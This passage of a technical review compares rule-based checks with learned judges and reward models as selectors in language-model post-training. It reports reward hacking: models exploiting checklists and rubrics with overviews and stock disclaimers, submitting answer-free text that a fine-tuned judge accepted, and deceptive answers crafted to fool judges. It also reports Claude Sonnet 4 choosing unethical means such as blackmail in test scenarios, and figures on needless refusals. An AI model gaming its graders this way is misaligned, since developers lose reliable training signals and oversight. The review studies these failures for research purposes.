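The two systems' accuracy levels are not comparable because the problems differ. Their trends also conflict less than they appear to. AERO's questions became harder from round to round, so its falling accuracy does not prove that the model became a worse judge. The reference answers came from DeepSeek-R1, which may have made mistakes on the hardest questions. EasyRL's rising figures come from relabeling the same pool of problems each round, which is a better test of the labeler. But EasyRL's accuracy also fell steeply on the leftover problems that it added to its training data.

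The true labels offset that fall. In the first round, EasyRL trained on 2,000 true labels and 7,483 of its own, and about 46% of all the labels were correct. By the third round it added only 2,284 of its own labels. Although most of these were wrong, the share of all labels that were correct rose to about 54%.

The two systems also treat agreement in opposite ways. EasyRL starts with problems on which the model agrees with itself and postpones the uncertain ones, which makes its early labels more reliable. AERO discards questions with strong agreement because the model has little to learn from them, so the remaining practice is more challenging.

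Both models improved despite many wrong labels, which fits the finding that unrelated errors partly cancel. AERO raised the seven-billion-parameter model's average over nine benchmarks from 45.7 to 48.5, compared with 46.9 when a majority vote replaced the second check. These are the best results from the five rounds, so they would not show a late decline. EasyRL's average on five mathematics tests rose from 37.1 after one round to 40.3 after three, then fell to 39.5 after five. True labels for part of the data seem to make the loop more stable, but neither comparison separates their effect from that of the choice of problems.

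### When people's preferences change too

Even fresh human judgments may not be independent of the model. People who read a model's output every day may come to like its style, and a reward model trained on their latest comparisons would learn a preference that the model helped create. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that slanted writing assistants can shift their users' opinions.

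Their theory extends the one by Ferbach and colleagues. Users still choose among K samples, but a list of numbers w now represents their preferences, and a sample scores higher the better its features match w. After each round, the preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the model's output:

**w_new = (1 − β) · w_old + β · (average features of the new output)**

Here β is the speed at which people adapt. The simplest case has two styles, with features of +1 and −1, so their scores are w and −w. Suppose the model starts with equal shares, w is 0.1, β is 0.2 and K is very large. The favored style then starts with an advantage of 0.2, as in the earlier example. Its share is 73% after five rounds and 88% after ten if preferences are fixed, but 80% and 99.8% if they adapt, because the advantage then grows.

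The style a model starts with can override users' initial preference. Suppose the model writes in the first style 70% of the time and users slightly prefer the second, with w at −0.05. After one round, the first style's share has fallen only to 68%, but exposure to it has moved w to +0.03. From then on, selection favors the first style, which takes over.

With a fixed score, the model ends up producing the highest-scoring samples wherever it starts, as long as it can produce them. Wei and colleagues prove that when preferences adapt and there is no reference data, the model and its users can settle on any single output with distinct features, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and people's preferences. They call this winner lock-in. With enough reference data, the model and its users reach the same end point wherever they start. Experiments with small images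 and with news text from GPT-2 agreed with the theory.

The amount of reference data needed can be large. In the two-style example, reference data split equally between the styles must make up at least half of each round's data to bring the shares back to 50% each. With 10% reference data, the winning style settles at about 94%, compared with 79% under a fixed preference, and the starting point still determines which style wins.

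## Written criteria applied by a model, and combined pipelines

Developers can write down the scoring criteria and use a model only to apply them. This is still learned scoring, because a model assigns the scores, but people can read and edit the criteria as they would a rule. A reward model's criteria are instead stored in its parameters, where nobody can read them, and may shift each time developers retrain the model.

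### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. People or a model write the rubric, often a new one for each prompt. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the marks. A checklist works the same way, with the criteria phrased as yes-or-no questions.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the following formula. The weight is w, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 if not. Undesirable traits have negative weights, and a response earns those points by avoiding the trait:

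**Score = (sum of w · g for desirable traits + sum of |w| · (1 − g) for undesirable traits) / sum of all |w|**

Suppose a user asks how often to water a newly planted tree, and a model writes a short answer and a long one:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says how often to water | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to check the soil and why | 3 | How, but not why | Yes |
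| Mentions hot or dry weather | 2 | No | Yes |
| Includes irrelevant material | −2 | No | Yes |

If the judge requires both parts of the second criterion, the short answer gets (5 + 0 + 0 + 2)/12, or 58%, and the long one gets (5 + 3 + 2 + 0)/12, or 83%. A lenient judge would accept half an explanation, raising the short answer to 83% as well. Changing the last weight from −2 to −6 puts the short answer ahead by 69% to 63%, even with the strict judge.

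None of these criteria measures whether the advice is correct, so the long answer would still get 83% if it recommended enough water to rot the roots.

### Checklists compared with reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested the method on 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, small models wrote responses of varying quality, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct listed the ways a response could fail. This list became a weighted checklist.

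Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model being trained, then wrote two responses to each instruction. The large model scored every response 25 times on each item, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the program's result counted for half of that item's score. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the small model on them with DPO.

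They repeated the training with two public reward models choosing the better response, and again with the same 72-billion-parameter judge but no checklist. The first three benchmarks in the table test whether a model follows explicit requirements, and the last two test general responses:

| Selector | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
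| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The paper's title overstates this result. Only the checklist method improved on all five benchmarks, but the Skywork reward model did better on both general ones. About half of Skywork's lead on AlpacaEval disappears in the length-corrected version. When training started from a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the checklist method scored 51.7 on FollowBench, below the 55.8 from ordinary fine-tuning on conversations.

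Comparing the judge's results with and without a checklist is more informative, because the same model did the judging both times. Without a checklist, its choices made the small model worse on every benchmark. The programs explain only part of the difference, since the checklist method still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them. In one example, a user asked for a sentence to be translated into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

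The reward models were better at predicting which of two responses people prefer. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of this ability, the Skywork reward model scored 93.0 and the checklists 71.4. The researchers say their method is no substitute for safety training. It also takes a lot of computation, as scoring all the responses took about four days on eight high-end processors.

Models sometimes learned to exploit early versions of the checklists by writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

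### How rubrics fail

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between a judge misapplying a rubric and the rubric itself being incomplete. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The judge was the cheap and relatively weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models checked the judges' scores but played no part in the training.

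At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge for which all three panel members rejected the credit. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, so testing it then would have given little warning. Training then steered the model towards the judge's mistakes. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450.

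The judge made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. It gave credit to responses that met only part of a multi-part criterion, only implied the required point, or made a related point instead. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubrics. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared responses without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

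The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% went to correctness or to avoiding something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that asks for advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer.

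These results come from one training run per setting, and the link to the rubrics' weights is a correlation. The panel may also miss some of the same errors the judges miss.

Other researchers have proposed remedies for both problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template is less likely to earn full marks, but this cannot supply a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training.

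### Judging responses against a safety policy

Safety training is a natural use for written criteria, because developers usually have a policy on which requests a model should refuse and how. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe OpenAI's method. Despite the name, a language model applies the rules. They split the policy into simple statements, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the response judges the user. A grader model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is:

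**Total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N**

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to responses whose correct ranking followed from the policy. They needed human labels for only 518 responses, which they used to refine the grader's instructions. The grader's accuracy on individual statements was 44% with the smallest model and 94% with the largest.

Human evaluators then compared three models, each of which had gone through reinforcement learning:

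| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human-labeled safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Written rules with a model as grader | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Using the written rules made the model slightly less safe but greatly reduced needless refusals. An initial model trained on the human-labeled data had refused every safe request in the test because the data contained too few needless refusals with low ratings. Mu and colleagues repaired that data before the comparison in the table. With written rules, they could generate whatever examples were missing. The evaluators were members of the research team but did not know which model had written each response.

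The same rules also selected training data. A model wrote an ideal response to each prompt along with several flawed ones, and the graders checked that each had the intended traits. The ideal responses became fine-tuning data. In a test with a medium-sized model, using the rules only to produce this data improved safety moderately, and using them in the reward as well improved it more.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a later method for its reasoning models. The developers put the relevant safety policy in the prompt, and a model reasons about the policy before it answers. A reward model, which is also given the policy, filters the results. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it.

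The same reward model also scores outputs in the reinforcement learning that follows, so any bias it has can affect training twice. OpenAI reports that o1 beat GPT-4o and other leading models on safety tests. Those comparisons support the procedure as a whole but do not show how much the filter contributed.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is broader than a safety policy. When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions of Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also credits several Claude models with feedback on drafts and, in many cases, with first-draft text.

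The constitution mostly explains aims and reasons instead of listing criteria. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they worry about what a model learns from following a narrow rule. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions may conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. They present this as their current understanding and cite no experiment for it.

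A document that relies on judgment leaves more decisions to the model that applies it. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, a critique, argues that this makes the training process crucial and asks Anthropic to publish at least an overview of it.

### Llama 3

Meta combined nearly every kind of selector to train Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Like Llama 2, it was trained in repeated rounds, in this case six. The latest model usually generated 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and a reward model selected the best.

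Meta then cleaned the data with hand-written rules. Early rounds had produced too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies. The rules removed or edited such samples and limited the share containing phrases such as "I'm sorry". The report explains the purpose of these rules but does not compare training with and without them.

Meta then applied two learned scores. Under the first, a sample was high quality if its reward model score was in the top quarter. For the second, Llama 3 graded general English samples on three qualities and code samples on two, and only samples with full marks counted as high quality. Meta says the two scores had "high disagreement rates" but gives no figure. It kept samples that passed either test because this found the most good samples in an internal test set.

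That is evidence about recall, which says nothing about how many bad samples came along. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 samples are good, and that each scorer independently keeps 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones:

| Samples kept | Good | Bad | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that pass one particular scorer | 240 | 60 | 60% | 80% |
| Those that pass either | 336 | 114 | 84% | 75% |
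| Those that pass both | 144 | 6 | 36% | 96% |

Frequent disagreement is unsurprising when most candidates are decent. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that judges' average scores for the best and worst of a group of strong models differed by only about 1.5 points, compared with 3.5 among weaker models. The judges also agreed poorly on individual samples.

Meta tested a stricter filter for code. Earlier versions of Llama 3 judged correctness and style, and only samples with full marks on both stayed in the data. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter removed too many hard problems. Meta then revised some of the hardest samples until they passed, which restored the balance between quality and difficulty. Learned scorers can thus filter out hard problems, as answer checks do.

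A single cutoff for all topics can have a similar effect. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) looked at reward scores in a public dataset and found that such a cutoff could leave mostly mathematics and code, since many responses to requests for advice or creative writing scored very low.

The largest Llama 3 model did not benefit from training on its own code and sometimes got worse. Meta addressed this by running the code. The model wrote solutions and unit tests for about a million programming dialogues, and Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them. But after a failure, the model could change either the code or the test. Passing therefore showed that the code and test agreed, which is weaker evidence of correctness than passing an independently written test.

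For tool use, such as web searches, Meta skipped rejection sampling entirely because it saw no gains on its benchmarks.

### DeepSeek's rules and reward models

According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because they resist manipulation. Rules scored mathematics problems with definite answers and code with test cases. A reward model scored creative writing and, much like the hybrid checkers for mathematics, compared free-form answers with a reference. The reward model's training data included the reasoning behind each score, which DeepSeek says helps to prevent reward hacking.

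DeepSeek used rules alone for the next model's reasoning tasks. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the model developed, quotes the finding that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also abandoned reward models that score each step of a solution, because it found steps hard to define and judge and expected a learned step scorer to lead to reward hacking and need repeated retraining.

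*DeepSeek-R1* adds that rewards from a model become easier to exploit as training continues. Experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues support this for the weak judge but not for the strong one, because the share of the strong judge's newly awarded credit that was wrong did not grow. DeepSeek's choice made sense where reliable answer checks existed, but it does not show that every model-based reward deteriorates.

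DeepSeek's first version, trained only with rules for accuracy and format, mixed languages and was hard to follow. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, DeepSeek therefore added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. For the later fine-tuning data, it also used a model to judge some answers and removed reasoning that was hard to read. It added about 200,000 samples of writing and other general tasks to the 600,000 reasoning samples.

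The final stage brought back learned preference rewards to improve helpfulness and safety. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, suggests that this was possible only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. Testing that explanation would require running the stages in a different order.

### Filtering and rewriting in 2026

Filtering methods differ across model reports from 2026. For example, K2-Horizon skipped correctness filtering in one phase, while Marathoner kept only attempts that passed every unit test. Neither example shows how a learned filter would have handled the same data.

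*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for safety data at Anthropic. Its benchmark puts a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means in 22% of cases. The researchers generated similar situations, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge confirmed that the model had behaved well, and fine-tuned the model on them.

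That lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used in RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was itself a poor judge of such situations. Changing how the responses were written made a much larger difference:

| Fine-tuning data | Rate of unethical behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations, filtered by a judge | 15% |
| The same, written with extra ethical instructions and then filtered | About 3% |
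| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

For the third row, the researchers removed the extra instructions before training, much as OpenAI removed its policy. The resulting responses more often explained why an action would be wrong. The judge's filter checked only the model's actions, so it also kept responses that avoided the unethical option without considering it. Some of these comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the gap.

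In the rewriting step, Claude reviewed each response against the relevant part of the constitution and revised it. A filter could only have chosen among responses already written. Kutasov and colleagues ran these tests on Claude Sonnet 4 and expect newer models to need fewer separate steps.

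## Experiments that compare the two directly

Large pipelines use rules and learned scorers on different tasks and at different stages, so their overall results can't be used to determine which kind of selector works better. A direct comparison changes the selector and keeps the model, the prompts and the training method the same. Most of these comparisons use reinforcement learning, which gives a model far more chances to adapt to a selector than a few rounds of rejection sampling do.

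### Answer checks with a judge as backup

Huang and colleagues tested answer checkers for mathematics first on a fixed set of 8,000 answers labeled by GPT-4o, and then as rewards in training. On the fixed set, about 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected many correct answers. The simplest checker, which mostly compares text, accepted an average of 86% of a strong model's correct answers. Two others that can interpret mathematical notation accepted 92% to 93%. The checkers accepted a larger share of weaker models' correct answers, probably because stronger models also solve problems with complicated answers that can be written in many equivalent ways.

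Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier to recover the rejected answers. The rules check each answer first, and a language model then judges only those the rules reject. The model can therefore only add to the set of accepted answers, and some of the answers it adds are wrong.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a collection of mathematics problems, using a different checker in each run. The judges in the second and third rows are the same 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning for this task. Precision and recall come from the fixed set, and the last column is the average on six mathematics tests after training:

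| Checker | Precision | Recall | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| Rules and an ordinary judge | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| Rules and the same judge, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
| Rules and general-verifier, another fine-tuned judge | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 |

The model scored 41.0 before training, so the rules alone account for most of the improvement. The ordinary judge added 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter.

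The second and third checkers have nearly the same precision and recall, but training with them went very differently. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward matched GPT-4o's assessment for about 450 steps and then rose sharply while that assessment fell. The model had learned to submit text that contained no real answer but that the judge accepted. The table shows the best checkpoint of each run, so the 55.6 was measured before the worst of the decline.

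The rules alone also led to higher scores than the fine-tuned judge on two other datasets. On a harder mathematics collection, the model scored 58.7 with the rules and 55.5 with the judge. On general science questions, it scored 41.4 with the rules and 35.9 with the judge, slightly below its score before training. Another fine-tuned judge, general-verifier, beat the rules on both datasets, so fine-tuning a judge does not always make it exploitable.

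A fixed test contains ordinary attempts to solve the problems and few of the strange outputs that a model may produce after hundreds of updates against one judge. Huang and colleagues therefore attacked the judges with 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. Fine-tuning had raised the success rate of one kind from 21.7% to 35.0%.

This test did not fully predict the training results either. Several kinds of deceptive answer fooled the ordinary judge more than 20% of the time, but the model trained with that judge never exploited these weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to find them, in which case a stronger one might. Larger judges were usually harder to fool, though a 72-billion-parameter judge specialized in mathematics still accepted 12% of the deceptive answers on average.

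The most robust judge was xVerify, a classifier that gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. The main kinds of deceptive answer fooled its three-billion-parameter version at most about 1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, the gap between its reward and GPT-4o's assessment stayed within 0.004. They argue that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more opportunity to influence the judge. That is plausible, but xVerify also differs from the exploited judge in size and training data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of leaving out the reasoning.

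### The same judge on harder answers

The success of general-verifier depended on the setting. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on two datasets with three checkers each. One was the dataset from Huang and colleagues' main experiment, which has mostly short numerical answers. The other has answers such as matrices, equations and piecewise functions, which are much harder to compare. The model averaged 13.3 across the benchmarks before training and reached these scores afterwards:

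| Checker | Trained on short answers | Trained on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general-purpose model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of checker made little difference on short answers. On complex answers, training with the rules improved the model only slightly, training with the small judge left it worse than before, and training with the large judge more than doubled its score.

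Aggarwal and colleagues also compared the checkers with human verdicts on 168 disputed answers. The rules matched the human verdicts on 6% of them, general-verifier on 83% and GPT-OSS-120B on 95%. The rules scored so low because the test contained only answers on which they disagreed with o3, a strong OpenAI model that was usually right. A developer using this test to choose between the rules and general-verifier would have chosen general-verifier, which did more harm in training.

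In Huang and colleagues' study, general-verifier checked only the answers that the rules had rejected, and most of the answers were short, whereas here it checked every answer on its own. The large judge may also have had an advantage, because the reference answers for the complex problems came from a majority vote over GPT-OSS-120B's answers.

In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues addressed the mismatch between a judge's training data and the outputs it has to score by training the judge on outputs from the model it would later score. They then used the judge's comparisons of several responses as the reward. This gave better results on mathematics and instruction-following tasks than rule-based checks or ordinary reward models. It also did better than prompting the larger GPT-OSS-120B to judge.

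### Unit tests and a learned score

Software tasks allow a different kind of hybrid. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a learned scorer to estimate the probability s that an attempt at a programming task succeeds. They combined it with unit tests to calculate a reward:

- **Tests passed:** 1 + s
- **Tests failed:** s
- **Attempt unfinished:** s − 0.5

Since s lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt can never receive a higher reward than one that passes. The tests separate passing attempts from failing ones, and the score ranks attempts within each group. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid, the judge could overturn a rejection, which allowed the model to get full rewards for empty answers.

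A model trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone. A single pass or fail gives no information when every attempt at a task fails, whereas the score still distinguishes between them. With the learned score alone, the model improved faster at first but did less well later. On four other benchmarks the two single rewards were about equal:

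| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and learned score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Learned score only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated learned score | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The scorer learned from attempts labeled by running tests, so it mostly extends a rule's labels to new cases. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about reward models trained on human preferences.

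The scorer in the last row looked good at first. Two early scorers were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, the first led to steady improvement, but the second made training collapse.

Shum and colleagues found the difference with two other measures. The second scorer's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random successful attempt above a random failed one, was 0.095 lower. A scorer is well calibrated if its scores match actual success rates, so that about 90% of attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed. The first scorer was about three times as well calibrated as the second.

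Picking the best attempt depends only on the top of the ranking, while reinforcement learning uses every score. For rejection sampling, the right way to measure scoring quality probably depends on how responses are selected. Keeping one response per prompt requires a reliable top choice, but if responses are kept whenever they reach a minimum score, scores must also be comparable across prompts.

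### Reward models on mathematics and conversation

Mathematics and code favor rules because they have right answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also included open-ended conversation. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the source of the prompts and the reward.

The mathematics prompts came from competitions and had known answers, which a rule could check. The web prompts were mostly science questions, and general-verifier compared the responses with reference answers. The chat prompts were open-ended requests without references. For any of these sources, a reward model could score the whole response without seeing a reference. The first two tests in the table cover mathematics, the third covers code, and the last two cover conversation:

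| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, general-verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

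On mathematics prompts, replacing the rule with a reward model changed most results only slightly. The rule still worked slightly better on the hardest problems and on code. On web prompts, the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 12.7 points with little change in mathematics. The reward model could help more there because answers to broad questions differ in more ways than whether the final result is right.

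The model trained on chat prompts did best at conversation, but it had no rule-based counterpart because those prompts have no reference answers. Its lead over the other models comes partly from the prompts. The two rows for web prompts better isolate the selector's effect, although the alternative there was a learned judge rather than a rule-based filter.

Language models also graded the conversation tests, so part of the gain could come from preferences that the reward model and the graders share. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval lead over the model trained with a rule shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. The ranking stayed the same, and most of the lead on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and formatting.

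A reward model that never saw a reference answer thus almost matched an exact check in mathematics. Yin and colleagues trained for only 60 steps, which may explain why they did not see the exploitation that Huang and colleagues found, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge worked well for about 450 steps. Yin and colleagues' results support using a good reward model for a short run, but the risk in longer runs remains untested.

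Their study also bears on the suggestion that preference rewards worked for DeepSeek-R1 only because they came after its reasoning training. Yin and colleagues trained with a rule on mathematics and a reward model on chat, in both orders:

| Order | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, then reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Reward model, then rule | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

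Starting with the rule gave better mathematics results, but the preference reward model also worked without a reasoning stage before it, at least at this scale.

### Admission rules and rewards in self-play

Reinforcement learning on existing prompts leaves one job of a selector in the background, which is deciding what enters the training data at all. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied this job separately from scoring. In their self-play system, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model writes its own programming tasks and then solves them:

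1. The model writes a short Python function and an input for it.
2. A program runs the function. A rule, which they call the gate, admits the task only if the function runs and gives the same output twice.
3. The model predicts the output of each admitted task 16 times without running the code.
4. Both the task and the predictions earn rewards, and GRPO updates the model.

The experiment used two rewards for predictions. A grounded reward compares each prediction with the function's real output. An agreement reward gives each prediction the share of the 16 predictions that match it, so 16 identical wrong predictions all get the full reward of 1. If only four predictions are correct and the other 12 all differ from one another, the correct ones get 0.25.

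The model earns a higher reward for writing a task when predictions of the task's output fail more often. The predictions are checked against either the real output or the output the model claimed when it wrote the task.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simple language with 15 operations, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its output. The table shows accuracy after training, compared with about 0.14 for Python and 0.53 for the simple language before it:

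| Gate | Tasks judged by | Predictions judged by | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
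| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every run learned with the gate on, even when the rewards never used the real output, but without the gate every Python run fell almost to zero.

The results in the simple language help separate two causes. With the agreement reward, the model learned in both languages to give matching answers whether or not they were correct. With the grounded reward, only the Python runs collapsed. Python functions can depend on chance or on how the computer displays a number, so the data filled with tasks that had no stable right answer. The simple language cannot produce such tasks, so a gate matters less there when the reward is grounded.

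An accurate reward in one part of a system can speed up a failure in another. Without the gate, judging tasks by their real output made the model collapse faster when agreement determined the prediction reward. Pu and colleagues attribute this to cleaner tasks, which make it easier for the model's answers to agree, whether or not they are right.

### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the failed tasks through the gate, using agreement and claimed outputs for the rewards. A 5% leak raised the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the test tasks fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but only 0.004 at 40%, so a developer who watched only test accuracy would have missed the early warning from the widening gap.

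An average over several kinds of test would not have shown even the collapse, because at a 40% leak the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

The threshold is much lower than the theory of imperfect selectors suggests. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that wrong answers take over when φ − ψ falls to zero, but with a 40% leak it is still 0.6, because the gate admits all valid tasks. That theory and the breakdown point both assume that the selector's errors do not affect what the generator writes next, whereas in self-play the bad tasks that get through influence later ones.

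A late leak also did harm. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps, then introduced a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the run that kept the strict gate. This is hard to reconcile with the other experiment, in which a 5% leak from the start did almost no harm. Random variation between runs may explain part of the difference, so the exact thresholds are less certain than the overall pattern.

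### How far the result about the gate extends

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without one. They base the first claim on three combinations of rewards tested with the gate on. They did not test a fourth, in which the claimed output determines the task reward and the real output determines the prediction reward, although it would probably have been stable too. All the runs used one small model and one type of task, predicting a program's output.

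The claim also goes beyond what this gate can do. The gate ensures that a task has a definite answer, but not that the model finds it, so the agreement reward can still reinforce a repeated mistake. Training on majority votes collapsed in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, so valid questions alone are probably not enough in every setting.

The second claim is also too broad, because the grounded runs in the simple language stayed near their starting level without an explicit gate and learned little, if anything. The test had only 150 items, so the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 to 0.63 with it could be chance.

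None of the runs used a reward model, so the study does not compare rules with learned scores. It is more useful for deciding where to apply a rule. A check that took little compute and did not measure answer quality prevented failures that a correct reward for predictions could not. But it also let in too little new material. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the tasks the model wrote entered the data, and learning stalled. Letting in failed tasks did not help, and Pu and colleagues recommend adding tasks from outside instead.

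### Filtering a stronger model's answers

Comparisons of filters for fine-tuning data usually involve answers from a stronger model, called the teacher. In *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 generated 63,200 answers for each test of a filter. The researchers applied the filter, sampled 31,600 of the remaining answers, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. These are the results for filters on mathematics answers:

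| Filter | Mathematics | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200 answers) | 65.6 | 41.9 |
| Random half | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Shortest answers | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Only answers in English | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| Answers approved by a GPT model | 61.4 | 40.0 |
| No long paragraphs | 64.5 | 38.0 |

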